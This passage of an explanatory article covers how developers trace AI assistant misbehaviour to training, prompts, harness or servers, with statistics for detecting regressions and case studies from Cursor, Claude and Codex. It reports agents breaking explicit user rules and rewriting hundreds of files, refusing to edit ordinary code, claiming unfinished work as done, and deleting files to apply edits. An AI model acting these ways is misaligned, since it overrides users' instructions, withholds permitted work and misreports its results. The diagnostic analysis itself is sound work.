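# From user bug reports to training causes: how developers diagnose misbehaviour in AI assistants

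## What is a root cause when an AI assistant misbehaves?

An AI assistant is a trained language model with a good deal of ordinary software around it. Users complain that these assistants flatter them, ignore instructions, and report work as finished when it isn't. Before developers can fix such a fault, they have to find out which part of the system produces it, a process called root-cause diagnosis. The cause can be anything from a stray line in the user's own settings to a decision about training made months before release.

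*Strongly misaligned priorities in Claude make it violate rules*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes how the editor's built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's model Claude, broke a user's rules. The user, who was running a build from August 2025, had written project rules forbidding any "global formatting or linter fix". (A linter is a program that flags errors and untidiness in code, and its automatic fix can rewrite every file in a project.) The agent normally followed the rules, but it had lately begun to run these fixes anyway, changing hundreds of files. When the user asked why, the model answered that its "default training" to fix any problem on sight was overriding the rules. In the same post, the user still wondered whether the fault lay in the model, the agent, the system prompt or the way Cursor called the model.

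Complaints of this kind are common. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 logged coding sessions for moments when a programmer visibly pushed back against the agent. Of the 16,118 episodes they kept, 38% involved the agent breaking an explicit constraint. Such complaints aren't limited to Claude. In *Why does Codex repeat the same mistakes?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes repeatedly telling Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, not to build a certain kind of canned reply into a project.

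### Where the cause could lie

Training begins with pre-training, in which a network learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but is not yet an assistant. Habits that are common in the documents can carry over to the assistant. For example, programmers usually fix linter errors when they see them, and many examples of this appear in public code and discussions. Only the developer can inspect the collection unless it publishes it.

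In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. At OpenAI, these come from humans or existing models, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). If the examples show an agent tidying up every error it finds, the model will tend to do the same. Users cannot see these examples either.

Reinforcement learning (RL) then trains the model on responses it writes itself, which developers call rollouts. Each rollout gets a score, the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually combine several signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its published guidelines for model behaviour and whether users like the answer, and says the choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's final behaviour. If a signal rewarded a clean linter report and nothing penalised breaking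 a project rule, training would favour the behaviour the Cursor user saw. Tang and colleagues suggest something like this for coding agents in general, because tests can easily measure whether code is correct, while adherence to a user's constraints is harder to score. This is conjecture, since they had conversation logs but couldn't see any developer's reward signals. Checking it would require the developer's own records.

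The system prompt affects the assistant's behaviour after training. It contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. An instruction there to leave code free of errors might outweigh a user's rule. The company that writes the prompt can change it within hours. Users see the full text only if the company publishes it or somebody leaks it.

The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and manages its memory. Gabriel Chua of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), describes his company's agent as "Codex = Model + Harness + Surfaces", where the surfaces are the interfaces that people use. The harness can affect how a written rule reaches the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends the project's rule file as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic's documentation describes the file's content as "context,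 not enforced configuration". Some rule files load only when the agent opens a matching part of the project, and if one of those exceeds a size limit, the model receives only the beginning and a note to read the rest. Nahas, a user, claims in *Your CLAUDE.md Instructions Are Being Ignored* that the harness also wraps the rules in a remark that they "may or may not be relevant", and he cites GitHub issues in support.

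Harness updates can also change behaviour without any training. According to Claude Code's change log, Anthropic changed the built-in design guidance to treat Inter and Space Grotesk as good default typefaces. A user who then kept seeing those two fonts could easily blame the training data. The developer can inspect the whole harness, and users can inspect part of it. For example, OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes a log that shows which instruction files Codex loaded.

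The serving stack is the servers and code that run the trained model and return its output. A server might run the wrong version of a model or garble its output. Users get an error message when a request fails outright, but a fault that only lowers the quality of the output looks to them much like a worse model. Only the company running the servers can tell the difference.

The remaining possible cause is the user's own setup, which includes rule files, plug-ins, saved notes and settings. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions, and advises keeping each rule file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less reliably. The user can see this setup better than the developer, who may see little of it unless the user sends it. Someone who replied in the Cursor thread evidently suspected the setup, and advised shorter conversations and fewer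 irrelevant rules.

How often each layer is to blame depends a great deal on which problems one examines. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues classified 3,864 closed bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They attributed 37% to integration and configuration errors and only 10% to the AI's own logic and behaviour. But they were studying the tools around the models and did not count a model's occasional wrong answer as a bug, so the 10% figure does not show how often training causes a complaint about behaviour.

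### The counterfactual test

A symptom is the behaviour a user observes and reports, in this case the unwanted linter command. A root cause is the earliest factor in a developer's control whose removal would have prevented the symptom. A training cause is a root cause that lies in the training data, the reward signals or the training procedure.

A root cause must therefore be a factor without which the symptom would not have appeared, and one that a developer could remove or change and still have a working assistant. The second condition excludes pre-training. Without it there would have been no linter command, but only because there would have been no agent to run it. The root cause also depends on which developer we mean. Anthropic trains Claude and Cursor builds the software around it, so the earliest factor Cursor can change may be a line in a prompt, even if Anthropic could have prevented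 the same symptom at an earlier stage.

Sometimes two factors both qualify as root causes. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, and users began reporting that Claude Code would read a file and then refuse to edit it. *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, a commentator's blog post on rentierdigital.xyz, attributes this to both the harness and the model. The harness attached a reminder to every file the agent read, telling it to check for malware and to refuse to improve the code. Anthropic presumably meant the refusal to apply only to malware, but the wording left out that condition. The older model inferred it, while the new one "takes the instructions literally", according to Anthropic's migration guide (quoted in Huryn, 2026, *The Ultimate Guide to Claude Opus 4.7*).

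| | Model supplies the missing condition | Model reads literally |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder leaves the condition out | edits the file | refuses |
| Reminder spells the condition out | edits the file | edits the file |

On this account, changing either the reminder or the model stops the refusals. The word "earliest" doesn't settle which is the root cause, because the reminder was written before the model was trained, but training comes earlier in the chain of events behind any particular response. In practice one would blame the reminder because Anthropic can rewrite a sentence in an afternoon and had advertised the more literal reading as an improvement, so the label reflects a choice about where to intervene.

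The blogger's account may be wrong, and he acknowledges that Anthropic has not confirmed it. His post mentions that the same bug appeared earlier and was marked as fixed in February, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the older model reliably supplied the condition. On the day of the launch, Anthropic also raised Claude Code's default effort level, which governs how much reasoning the model does. That change is a confounder, because it coincided with the suspected cause and could also explain the effect.

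Two causes can also mask each other. Suppose the Cursor user's rule file was cut short before it reached the model, and the model would have ignored the rule even if it had received it. Repairing the file alone would not fix the behaviour, and neither would retraining the model alone. A developer who tried one remedy at a time would wrongly conclude that neither problem was a cause.

### Three claims that reports run together

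"Claude ignores my rules because of its training" contains three claims that need different evidence: that the model ignored the user's rules, that it has a stable tendency to do so, and that training produced this tendency.

To explain the behaviour itself, a developer needs a record of a particular occasion when it happened, including what the harness sent to the model. If the harness never sent the rule, the model did not break it. The Cursor post includes no such record, though its author reports referring to the rules in the prompts.

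Misbehaviour has to recur under varied conditions to show a stable tendency. Zhang and colleagues apply this test, allowing that a tool may have a functional fault if it goes wrong consistently when users phrase the same request in different ways. Recurrence across sessions alone can have several causes. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with at least one breakdown, the next session in the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. The model may well have stayed the same between sessions, but so did the code, the rule files and often the user. The Cursor user later added that GPT-5 and Grok Code, models from two other companies, had similar trouble. All three models may share a weakness, or the trouble may have come from Cursor and the user's rules, which were the same for all three.

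Showing that training produced a tendency requires comparing models that were trained differently. A developer can test versions from before and after a training stage, or run an ablation, which here means retraining without the suspected ingredient and measuring what changes. Developers can also search their reward signals for one that scores the behaviour highly, as OpenAI did when it traced its models' talk of goblins. This evidence helps distinguish a training bias, which is a systematic tendency learned in training, from a chance error.

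The Cursor user had only the model's own explanation of why it kept breaking rules. The model composed that explanation as it composes any reply, and nothing in the thread suggests that it had a record of its training to consult. The explanation is a plausible guess, but Tang and colleagues attributed only about 5% of the broken constraints they examined to a default habit overriding the user's rule. They put about 74% under "Instruction-Following Failure", a residual category for clear instructions that the agent did not follow, which does little more than restate the symptom. They could not determine a cause from the log in 27% of all episodes. Two human annotators working from the same records agreed on the symptom 79% of the time and on the cause 65% of the time.

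### The stages of diagnosis

In a full diagnosis, developers first confirm the report by checking whether the agent broke a rule that was in force and whether it does so more often than before. They then reproduce the behaviour, which for the linter command means running the same task under the same rule many times and counting the violations. Next, they localise the cause by changing one layer while keeping the others fixed. Users can do some of this themselves. Anthropic provides a safe mode in Claude Code that switches off the user's customisations, and if the problem disappears, the cause is among them. If it persists, there is little else the user can switch off.

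Once developers have narrowed the fault to a layer, they form hypotheses specific enough to be proved wrong, such as that a reward for clean linter output caused the behaviour, and test them by removing the suspected factor. They can apply the fix in a different layer from the cause. When an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering in 2025, OpenAI reduced the flattery with a new system prompt on a Sunday night and began restoring the previous model the next day, although it initially thought the cause was in training. Finally, developers rerun the original case, along with enough others to see whether the fix has broken something else.

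This sequence is familiar from ordinary debugging, where a fault usually sits in particular lines of code that somebody can read. A language model's habits are instead spread across billions of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a habit such as running a linter. The output also varies between runs, because the software usually picks each fragment of text partly at random from the likely candidates. A single bad run before a fix or a single clean run after it therefore proves little. The site rentierdigital.xyz recounts a case from the Opus 4.7 complaints in which a user set five copies of the agent to work on one job; three refused and two finished.

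A programmer can run the decisive test in seconds by deleting a suspect line and rerunning the program, but removing a suspect reward signal means repeating part of the training. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in one update. It believes that the changes behind the 2025 flattery, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the harm together. Ten such adjustments can be combined in 1,024 ways, far more than any developer would train. Going back to the previous model is much easier and took OpenAI about 24 hours, but it removes every change at once, so the symptom can disappear while the training cause remains unknown.

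## How can developers tell whether a reported change is real?

Diagnosis starts with confirming the report. Many users say that an assistant has changed, for example that it no longer finishes code or follows the rules. Developers often hear this through bug trackers, forums and social media. A surge of complaints may mean that the model has got worse, or it may mean that more people are using it or that one complaint has spread widely. To find out, a developer has to test both the old and new versions, and detecting a small change takes a surprisingly large test.

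### What a bug tracker contains

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI each have a public tracker on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users post bugs, feature requests and questions as "issues". Zhang and colleagues started with 26,675 issues from these trackers, including 6,051 closed bug reports. They read the closed reports and removed duplicates, complaints about obsolete versions, test entries by the tools' own developers, and problems that users had caused themselves. This left 3,864 bugs, which account for 31% of all Codex issues, 16% of those for Claude Code and only 4% of those for Gemini CLI. The sample therefore probably depends a good deal on how each company labels and closes its reports.

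Two authors judged the reports independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Three authors then worked out categories of root causes together from a sample of 600 issues and applied them to the rest. The kappa seems to cover only the selection of genuine bugs. Agreement about causes may well be lower, as it was among the annotators in Tang and colleagues' study of coding sessions.

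The 37% of bugs attributed to integration and configuration comprise 21.4% in connections between a tool and other services, including their APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other), and 15.9% in configuration and setup. "AI Logic & Behavior" accounts for 10% of bugs overall, ranging from 7% for Claude Code to 15% for Codex. In 145 of the 385 bugs in this category (3.8% of all bugs), the model failed to follow explicit instructions, and another 122 involved incorrect output. The category also includes 80 bugs in which the tool got the available models or subscription features wrong, some of which may be ordinary software faults.

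The 10% figure probably underestimates how often the model is to blame when users are unhappy. Zhang and colleagues excluded occasional wrong answers and open issues. A programmer can repair a broken login and close the report, but there is often no quick repair for a model that ignores a rule, so reports of that kind may stay open for longer. The study also removed duplicates, so model behaviour that annoyed a hundred users counts once, the same as a crash that affected one person. Zhang and colleagues suspect that users mostly report failures that stop their work, and tolerate or correct mediocre output.

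There may also be errors in the other direction. The authors inferred the causes from the descriptions, the discussions and any logs users had attached, without reproducing the bugs. In such a thread, a rule the harness never passed on looks just like one the model ignored. Zhang and colleagues mention that many failures actually came from hidden errors in earlier commands, or from missing feedback from them.

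### Why the number of complaints can mislead

The number of reports in a given week is the product of three quantities:

reports = sessions × share that go wrong × share of those that users report

Suppose people run a million sessions in a week, 2% go wrong, and users report 1% of the failures, which makes 200 reports. If there are 400 reports the next week, the number of sessions, the failure rate or the reporting rate may have doubled, and only the failure rate measures how the assistant behaves. The developer can count the sessions, which outsiders usually can't. But nobody directly observes the users who run into a fault and say nothing, or who switch to another product.

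Publicity makes people more likely to report a fault and perhaps more likely to notice it. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes an example from 2023. For months, many enthusiasts had been convinced from their own use that OpenAI's GPT-4 was deteriorating, and a widely shared claim was that the company had degraded it to save money. OpenAI denied this. Sceptics suggested that people notice more of a chatbot's limits the longer they use it. If so, complaints would rise even if the model stayed the same.

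An issue tracker's automatic rules can also hide complaints. *Claude Code's Issue Tracker at Scale* (azkore, 2026) describes that tracker's rules. Claude wrote the analysis at a user's request, and nobody seems to have confirmed its counts, but anyone can read the rules in the tracker's public files. A bot compares each new issue with earlier ones and comments if it finds a likely duplicate. Three days later, another bot closes the issue unless its author has objected with a thumbs-down. A third locks closed issues after a week, so nobody can add to them. Issues with fewer than ten thumbs-up get a "stale" label after two weeks without activity and close two weeks after that.

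A user whose bug persists then has to file a new issue, which the first bot may match with the locked one. Evidence about a single fault is then scattered across several closed threads. The rules also weaken the case for studying closed issues, which Zhang and colleagues chose because closure suggested that a report contained enough discussion, a resolution or a confirmed defect. An issue that a bot closed for inactivity may have none of these. Their data end in December 2025 and azkore's description dates from March 2026, so it isn't clear how much this affected their data.

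Session logs are better in this respect because they include the sessions that went well, which let Tang and colleagues report how often one breakdown followed another. But their method caught only faults that made a programmer visibly push back, and logs from different months may still come from different users and tasks.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

During the 2023 dispute, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June of that year. OpenAI offered these to programmers as snapshots, or versions it no longer changed, so the researchers could put the same questions to both. This is a much better comparison than one based on users' memories. The researchers did not test the ChatGPT website that many of the complaints were about.

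In the revised paper, GPT-4 correctly answered whether a number was prime 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June. In the first version, all 500 test numbers were prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "prime". AI as Normal Technology tested the snapshots on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". This suggests that GPT-4 was equally bad at the task in both months and only its default guess had changed.

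The revised paper used 500 primes and 500 composites, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. The June result fits a model that always answers "composite", but the March version got 84%, so it can't have always answered "prime". The results probably differ from AI as Normal Technology's because the composites differed in difficulty. AI as Normal Technology had excluded numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have such a factor. The March version could presumably recognise these easy cases, such as numbers ending in 5, and guessed "prime" for the hard ones. If that's right, both measurements were correct, and the June version had lost some ability to tell primes from composites.

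The main change was that GPT-4 had stopped writing out its reasoning. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. In March GPT-4 produced 638 characters on average, and in June fewer than four, enough for a bare "yes" or "no". Without the request for steps, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so about three quarters of the 33-point fall disappeared when neither version had to reason in writing. AI as Normal Technology distinguishes between a model's capabilities and its behaviour in response to a particular prompt, and argues that the paper showed a change only in behaviour. This may be little comfort to a user whose prompts have stopped working, but it gives the developer a reason to look for a change in how the model follows instructions.

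The apparent decline in programming was an artefact of the scoring. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy exercises from the website LeetCode and sent the output directly to the site's automatic judge. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10% because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which made the judge reject it. With the extra text removed, the rate rose from 52% to 70%, but an increase from 26 exercises to 35 is weak evidence of improvement. The changed format was still a real fault, because the prompt had asked for code only, and any program that relied on receiving only code would have broken.

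Artefacts can also make a model look better. On questions that required searching Wikipedia through a harness called LangChain, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. At least part of the gain again came from formatting. In one example, the March version found the right answer but didn't give it in the format the harness required, which caused an error. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

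### The winter-break hypothesis

In late 2023 users began to complain that GPT-4 had become lazy and left code unfinished. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints, said the behaviour wasn't intentional and promised to look into it, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* A popular explanation was that GPT-4 had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. System prompts often contain the current date, so the model could in principle respond differently in that month.

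Rob Lynch, whom CIO Dive identifies as head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, tested this. In a post that Willison quotes, he describes giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task under two system prompts, one dated May and one dated December, and collecting 477 answers for each. The answers' average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. He reported a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ from a t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages. If the date had no effect, a gap this large would turn up less than once in four million such experiments.

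Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths did not follow the bell curve a t-test assumes. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that he found no significant difference with a more suitable test. According to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, he couldn't reproduce the result and thought the gap was too small for users to notice anyway.

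The point about the bell curve is weaker than it sounds, because averages of 477 values follow a bell curve quite closely even when the values themselves don't, unless a few extreme ones dominate. The failed replication is more damaging, because a real effect should have been fairly easy to find again. Lynch's p-value implies that the gap was about a third of the standard deviation of the lengths, and about 140 answers per month are enough to detect a gap that size four times out of five.

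Even a successful replication would have compared only two dates, and later research shows why that isn't enough. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on standard benchmarks with every date of 2024 in the system prompt, changing nothing else. Between a model's best and worst dates, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on mathematical reasoning. They looked for patterns in the multiple-choice results and found no consistent trend over the year. The median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02, and a date that helped one model was no more likely than chance to help another. They also queried OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over a week in December 2025. Its accuracy varied by up to 4% from day to day, although running it twice with the same date always gave identical scores.

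Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, found something similar for six models. Changing the date changed the length of an individual answer by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. The month mattered most for Meta's Llama models, and January dates had an unusually large effect on one of them. For two other models, the year mattered most. Neither team tested GPT-4 Turbo or counted unfinished code, so their results can't settle what happened in December 2023. But they make it plausible that the difference Lynch found between his two prompts was real and had nothing to do with holidays. To test the hypothesis properly, he would have needed many dates from each season.

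The complaint probably had some substance, though users may have been wrong about the cause. In January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* announced a version of GPT-4 Turbo intended to reduce "laziness". The Decoder's *OpenAI ships less lazy GPT-4 model and lowers prices for GPT-3.5* noted that OpenAI did not explain what it had fixed.

### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose an update reduces the share of tasks an agent completes from 70% to 67%. Anthropic found a similarly small drop, of 3%, when it investigated complaints about Claude Code in 2026. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the 5% significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real drop (80% power).

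If each version attempts its own set of *n* tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates, which is the typical size of its chance fluctuation, is

√[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / *n*] = √(0.4311 / *n*)

At the 5% level, an observed difference counts as significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80% of tests, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, which makes 2.80 in total. Setting 2.80 standard errors equal to the drop of 0.03 and solving for *n* gives

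*n* = 2.80² × 0.4311 / 0.03² ≈ 3,750

tasks per version, or 7,500 runs altogether. The number falls quickly for larger changes, because the size of the drop enters as a square. A fall from 70% to 60% takes about 350 tasks per version, and a fall to 50% about 90.

An individual user who tries 50 tasks on each version is very unlikely to detect the smaller drop, because chance alone typically moves the difference by about 9 points. A test of this size would show the 3-point drop as significant only about 6% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate. About one user in three would see the worse version score higher. So when some users say a model has declined and others say it has improved, they may all be responding honestly to the same small drop, or to no change.

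### Running both versions on the same tasks

Much of this chance fluctuation arises because one version happens to get harder tasks than the other. If both versions attempt the same tasks, this source disappears. What matters then is *f*, the share of tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails, and the number of tasks becomes roughly

*n* = 2.80² × *f* / 0.03²

Similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If the two versions' results were independent, *f* would be about 43% and the formula would give about 3,750 again. But when Zahran and colleagues changed only the date, a median of 6.6% of test items switched between right and wrong. If *f* is that low, about 575 tasks are enough. Around 38 of them would flip, 28 from success to failure and 10 the other way, and this imbalance is the evidence of a decline.

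Changing the model version will probably flip more tasks than changing the date. On a US medical licensing exam, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June, while 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of those may have changed from one wrong answer to another, so at most 12.2% flipped. With that value of *f*, a developer would need about 1,060 tasks, which is still less than a third of the original number. The average conceals some of the change, because the June version corrected some old mistakes while making more new ones. A user whose questions were among the new mistakes would have seen a much steeper decline than 4 points.

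This saving depends on keeping everything else the same. A developer who compares this month's score with last month's has changed the date in the prompt along with the model. In Zahran and colleagues' experiments, moving the date by one day flipped a median of 4.3% of items. None of the eleven evaluation programs they examined fixes the date by default. Running both versions side by side under one fixed date is therefore safer than relying on a stored score.

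The tasks also have to be independent of one another. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked the models most of his questions in six wordings but counted the six as one unit in the statistics, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Likewise, running 3,750 different tasks is better than running 375 tasks ten times each. Repetition averages out the randomness in the model's output, but the result still depends on which 375 tasks the developer picked.

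Kaplan also recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. Chen and colleagues did something similar with an opinion survey. Two runs of the same version of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of answers changed between the two versions, far more than the model's randomness would explain. Without such a baseline, results like those of Kirgis and colleagues (2026) are hard to interpret. According to Kaplan's summary, they tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan notes that none of the studies of deployed models he reviews, including this one, stated how small a change it could have detected.

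That limit is especially important when a test finds no difference. If two versions each attempt a separate set of 500 tasks and both succeed on 70%, the result rules out a drop of more than about 6 points, but the 3-point drop could easily still be there. A developer who answers complaints by saying that its evaluations show no regression should therefore state the smallest regression they would have detected.

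Even a large test can miss a change if it measures the wrong thing. Kaplan trained two small open models on subtly harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run, his overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not move, although two of them shifted clearly. One of the models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90% of the advice in its training was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Most assistants are much larger and change for other reasons, so the pattern may not carry over. But operators or users can often turn reasoning on or off, and a developer who tests only the default setting may miss a fault that people using the other one see every day.

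## How are faults in software, prompts and servers ruled out?

Once developers have confirmed that an assistant's behaviour has changed, it makes sense to look first for causes outside training, because those are much easier to test. Developers can run the same model weights with a different prompt, harness or server. If the fault appears or disappears when they change one of these, they have found at least part of the cause without retraining the model. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of such a search in autumn 2025. Nobody outside the companies seems to have checked either account in full, though a user later found a fault that OpenAI had missed.

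### Changing one layer at a time

To diagnose the agent that kept running a linter its user had forbidden, the developer can run the same task many times in the product, then send the same request, including the rule, directly to the model through the API, without the product's system prompt or harness. If the model breaks the rule just as often, neither the system prompt nor the harness is needed to cause the fault, which leaves the weights and the servers as possible causes. If the violations disappear, something in the product contributes to them. The model may still contribute too, as with the malware reminder, which seems to have caused refusals only in a model that read it literally.

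| Comparison, with the same weights | Fault equally common on both sides | Fault more common on one side |
|---|---|---|
| Product and direct API | The product's prompt and harness are not needed for it | Something in the product contributes |
| Old harness and new harness | The update did not cause it | The update contributes |
| Prompt with and without one line | That line is not needed for it | That line contributes |
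| One hardware type and another | No fault is specific to either type, but both may share a bug | The serving stack contributes |

These conclusions hold only if the test is large enough to detect a difference and changes nothing else. The second condition can be hard to meet. For example, requests from the product and from the API may go to different servers. The model may also depend on its harness. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* describes GPT-5-Codex as "purpose-built" for Codex and recommends it only for coding tasks in Codex or similar environments. A poor result without the harness would be hard to interpret, because the model wasn't designed to work that way. Swapping in an older version of the harness is a fairer test, and users can do this too because Codex's command-line program is open source.

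Developers can sometimes rule out a software update with one exact comparison instead of statistics from thousands of trial runs. A harness turns a conversation into a sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If the old and new versions of the software send the model exactly the same tokens, the update can't have changed how the model responds to them.

### The Codex investigation of October 2025

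OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, and public complaints about Codex increased around the same time. In the forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a user wrote that the web version had been outstanding until about mid-September. The user said that since then roughly two thirds of tasks had hung or ended with "I could not do this task", and that Codex had ignored the designs it was given. The hanging tasks may point to a server fault, but a problem in almost any layer could cause Codex to ignore a design. Someone who replied much later asked which version of Codex people were using, which model, whether it hung or produced bad work, and how large their projects were. A developer needs such details to decide which comparison to run.

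In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Thibault "Tibo" Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gives OpenAI's account of the investigation (Tibo, 2025). OpenAI had seen no problem in its own use of Codex or in its main product metrics, but it still assigned some of its best engineers to the complaints full-time. It announced a plan on a Friday and published its findings a week later.

OpenAI began the plan by improving the /feedback command in Codex's command-line program. The new version let users classify a result as a bug, good, bad or something else and add a description. It also linked each report to the cluster of servers and the hardware that had handled the conversation, so engineers could trace a problematic conversation to the exact machine. With new internal tools, they began to triage more than 100 issues a day.

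Linking reports to hardware also lets developers compare failure rates without knowing what share of failures users report. Suppose older machines handle 5% of sessions but account for 10% of failure reports. They then produce about 2.1 times as many reports per session as the other machines. Users can't see which machine served them, so those on older machines have no reason to report a given fault more often. The likeliest explanation is that older machines fail about 2.1 times as often. This inference doesn't hold if the older machines also handle sessions from different users or times of day, so a developer has to check for that.

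OpenAI also tried to reduce the ways in which users' setups could differ. It moved all its employees to the setup that outside customers had. It then removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on or off without a new release, and was removing 80 more. Sixty independent switches allow about 10¹⁸ combinations, so two people with the same version of Codex might have been running different software. The drawback is that removing a flag can also remove a fault, so if complaints had fallen that week, OpenAI might not have known which flag had caused them.

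A dedicated team then spent Monday to Friday thinking of possible causes and testing them one by one, ruling out each cause or fixing it.

### What OpenAI found

To look for bad hardware, OpenAI trained statistical models to predict whether users kept using Codex from hour to hour. The models used features of the requests, including the hardware, cluster, time of day, operating system, Codex version and subscription plan. OpenAI also ran evaluations on every type of hardware, which showed "slight performance issues" on some older machines. The usage analysis gave this finding some support, and OpenAI removed the machines. Tibo doesn't say how large the difference was or how many sessions it affected.

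User reports suggested that compaction was a problem in Codex. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session has nearly filled the window, Codex compacts the conversation by having the model summarise it, clearing the window and starting again from the summary. OpenAI confirmed in evaluations that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Codex had sometimes been making summaries of summaries. OpenAI changed this and added a warning that encourages users to keep conversations short.

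The share of sessions that used compaction had also been growing, which could make Codex seem to decline even if no part of it got worse. Suppose the agent succeeds on 70% of tasks without compaction and 60% with it. If the share of tasks with compaction grows from 10% to 30%, the overall success rate falls from 69% to 67%. A developer who ran a fixed set of tasks on the old and new versions would find no change. OpenAI does not explain why compaction became more common even though it says the number of tokens per session had held fairly steady in recent weeks.

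Another problem involved editing files. Codex normally changes a file by writing a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. If the patch is faulty, the harness asks the model to try again. In some reports, the model had instead deleted the file and created it again. This works if the agent finishes, but an interruption after the deletion may leave the user without the file. OpenAI planned to limit risky sequences of edits in the following week and to improve future models to avoid this behaviour.

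Users had also complained that tasks took much longer. OpenAI found no general slowdown in its servers, and response times had improved. But in a few of the reported sessions, tasks took longer because the model kept retrying them and allowed more time on each attempt. OpenAI had designed GPT-5-Codex to be very persistent, and said it was working on models that handle long-running processes better.

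By contrast, a software bug caused Codex to switch languages in the middle of a sentence, though a user might reasonably suspect the training data. In OpenAI's example, an English explanation of some code ends in Korean. The bug was in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from. OpenAI estimated that it affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

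Tibo does not sort these findings by layer, but most of them fit fairly well into one.

| Finding | Layer | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse results on older hardware | Serving stack | Removed the hardware |
| Switching languages | Serving stack | Prepared a fix for release within days |
| Lower accuracy after repeated compaction | Harness | Improved the summaries and added a warning |
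| Deleting and recreating files | Model | Planned limits on risky edits, with the rest left to future models |
| Retrying with longer timeouts | Model | Left to future models |

Compaction is the least certain entry, because the harness decides when to summarise but the model writes the summary and has to work from it. In *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (19 November 2025), OpenAI described its new model as the first it had "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI had presumably started that training before the October investigation, but either way it was addressing the same weakness in both the harness and the model.

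Many of the squad's other checks found nothing important. Every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards performed equally well in evaluations, and an improvement to the patch tool cut token use by roughly 10%. Neither web search nor two months of changes to the prompts had caused a regression. Errors in choosing the working folder were no more common than before. Slow lookups of login details could add 50 milliseconds to a request, too little for anyone to notice.

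OpenAI also reviewed more than 100 code changes to its Responses API, the interface through which Codex reaches the model, and compared the exact tokens sent by versions from several months. The only difference was two extra line breaks around the description of the available tools. OpenAI concluded, after further analysis it does not describe, that these did not affect performance. That's plausible for average performance, but the line breaks could have altered individual answers. Zahran and colleagues found that moving the date in a prompt by one day changed whether a model got some questions right.

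OpenAI found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. It attributed the complaints to several smaller faults and to gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction. It set up a permanent team to monitor how Codex performs in real use.

OpenAI gave no sample sizes for the evaluations behind this conclusion, so outsiders can't tell how large a regression could have gone undetected. The complaints had increased around the launch of a new model, but Tibo describes no test of GPT-5-Codex against its predecessor in the same harness. The usage analysis included the model as a feature, but he reports no result for it. The old model may have been better for the tasks of users who preferred it, and checks on the harness and servers would not have shown this.

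### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

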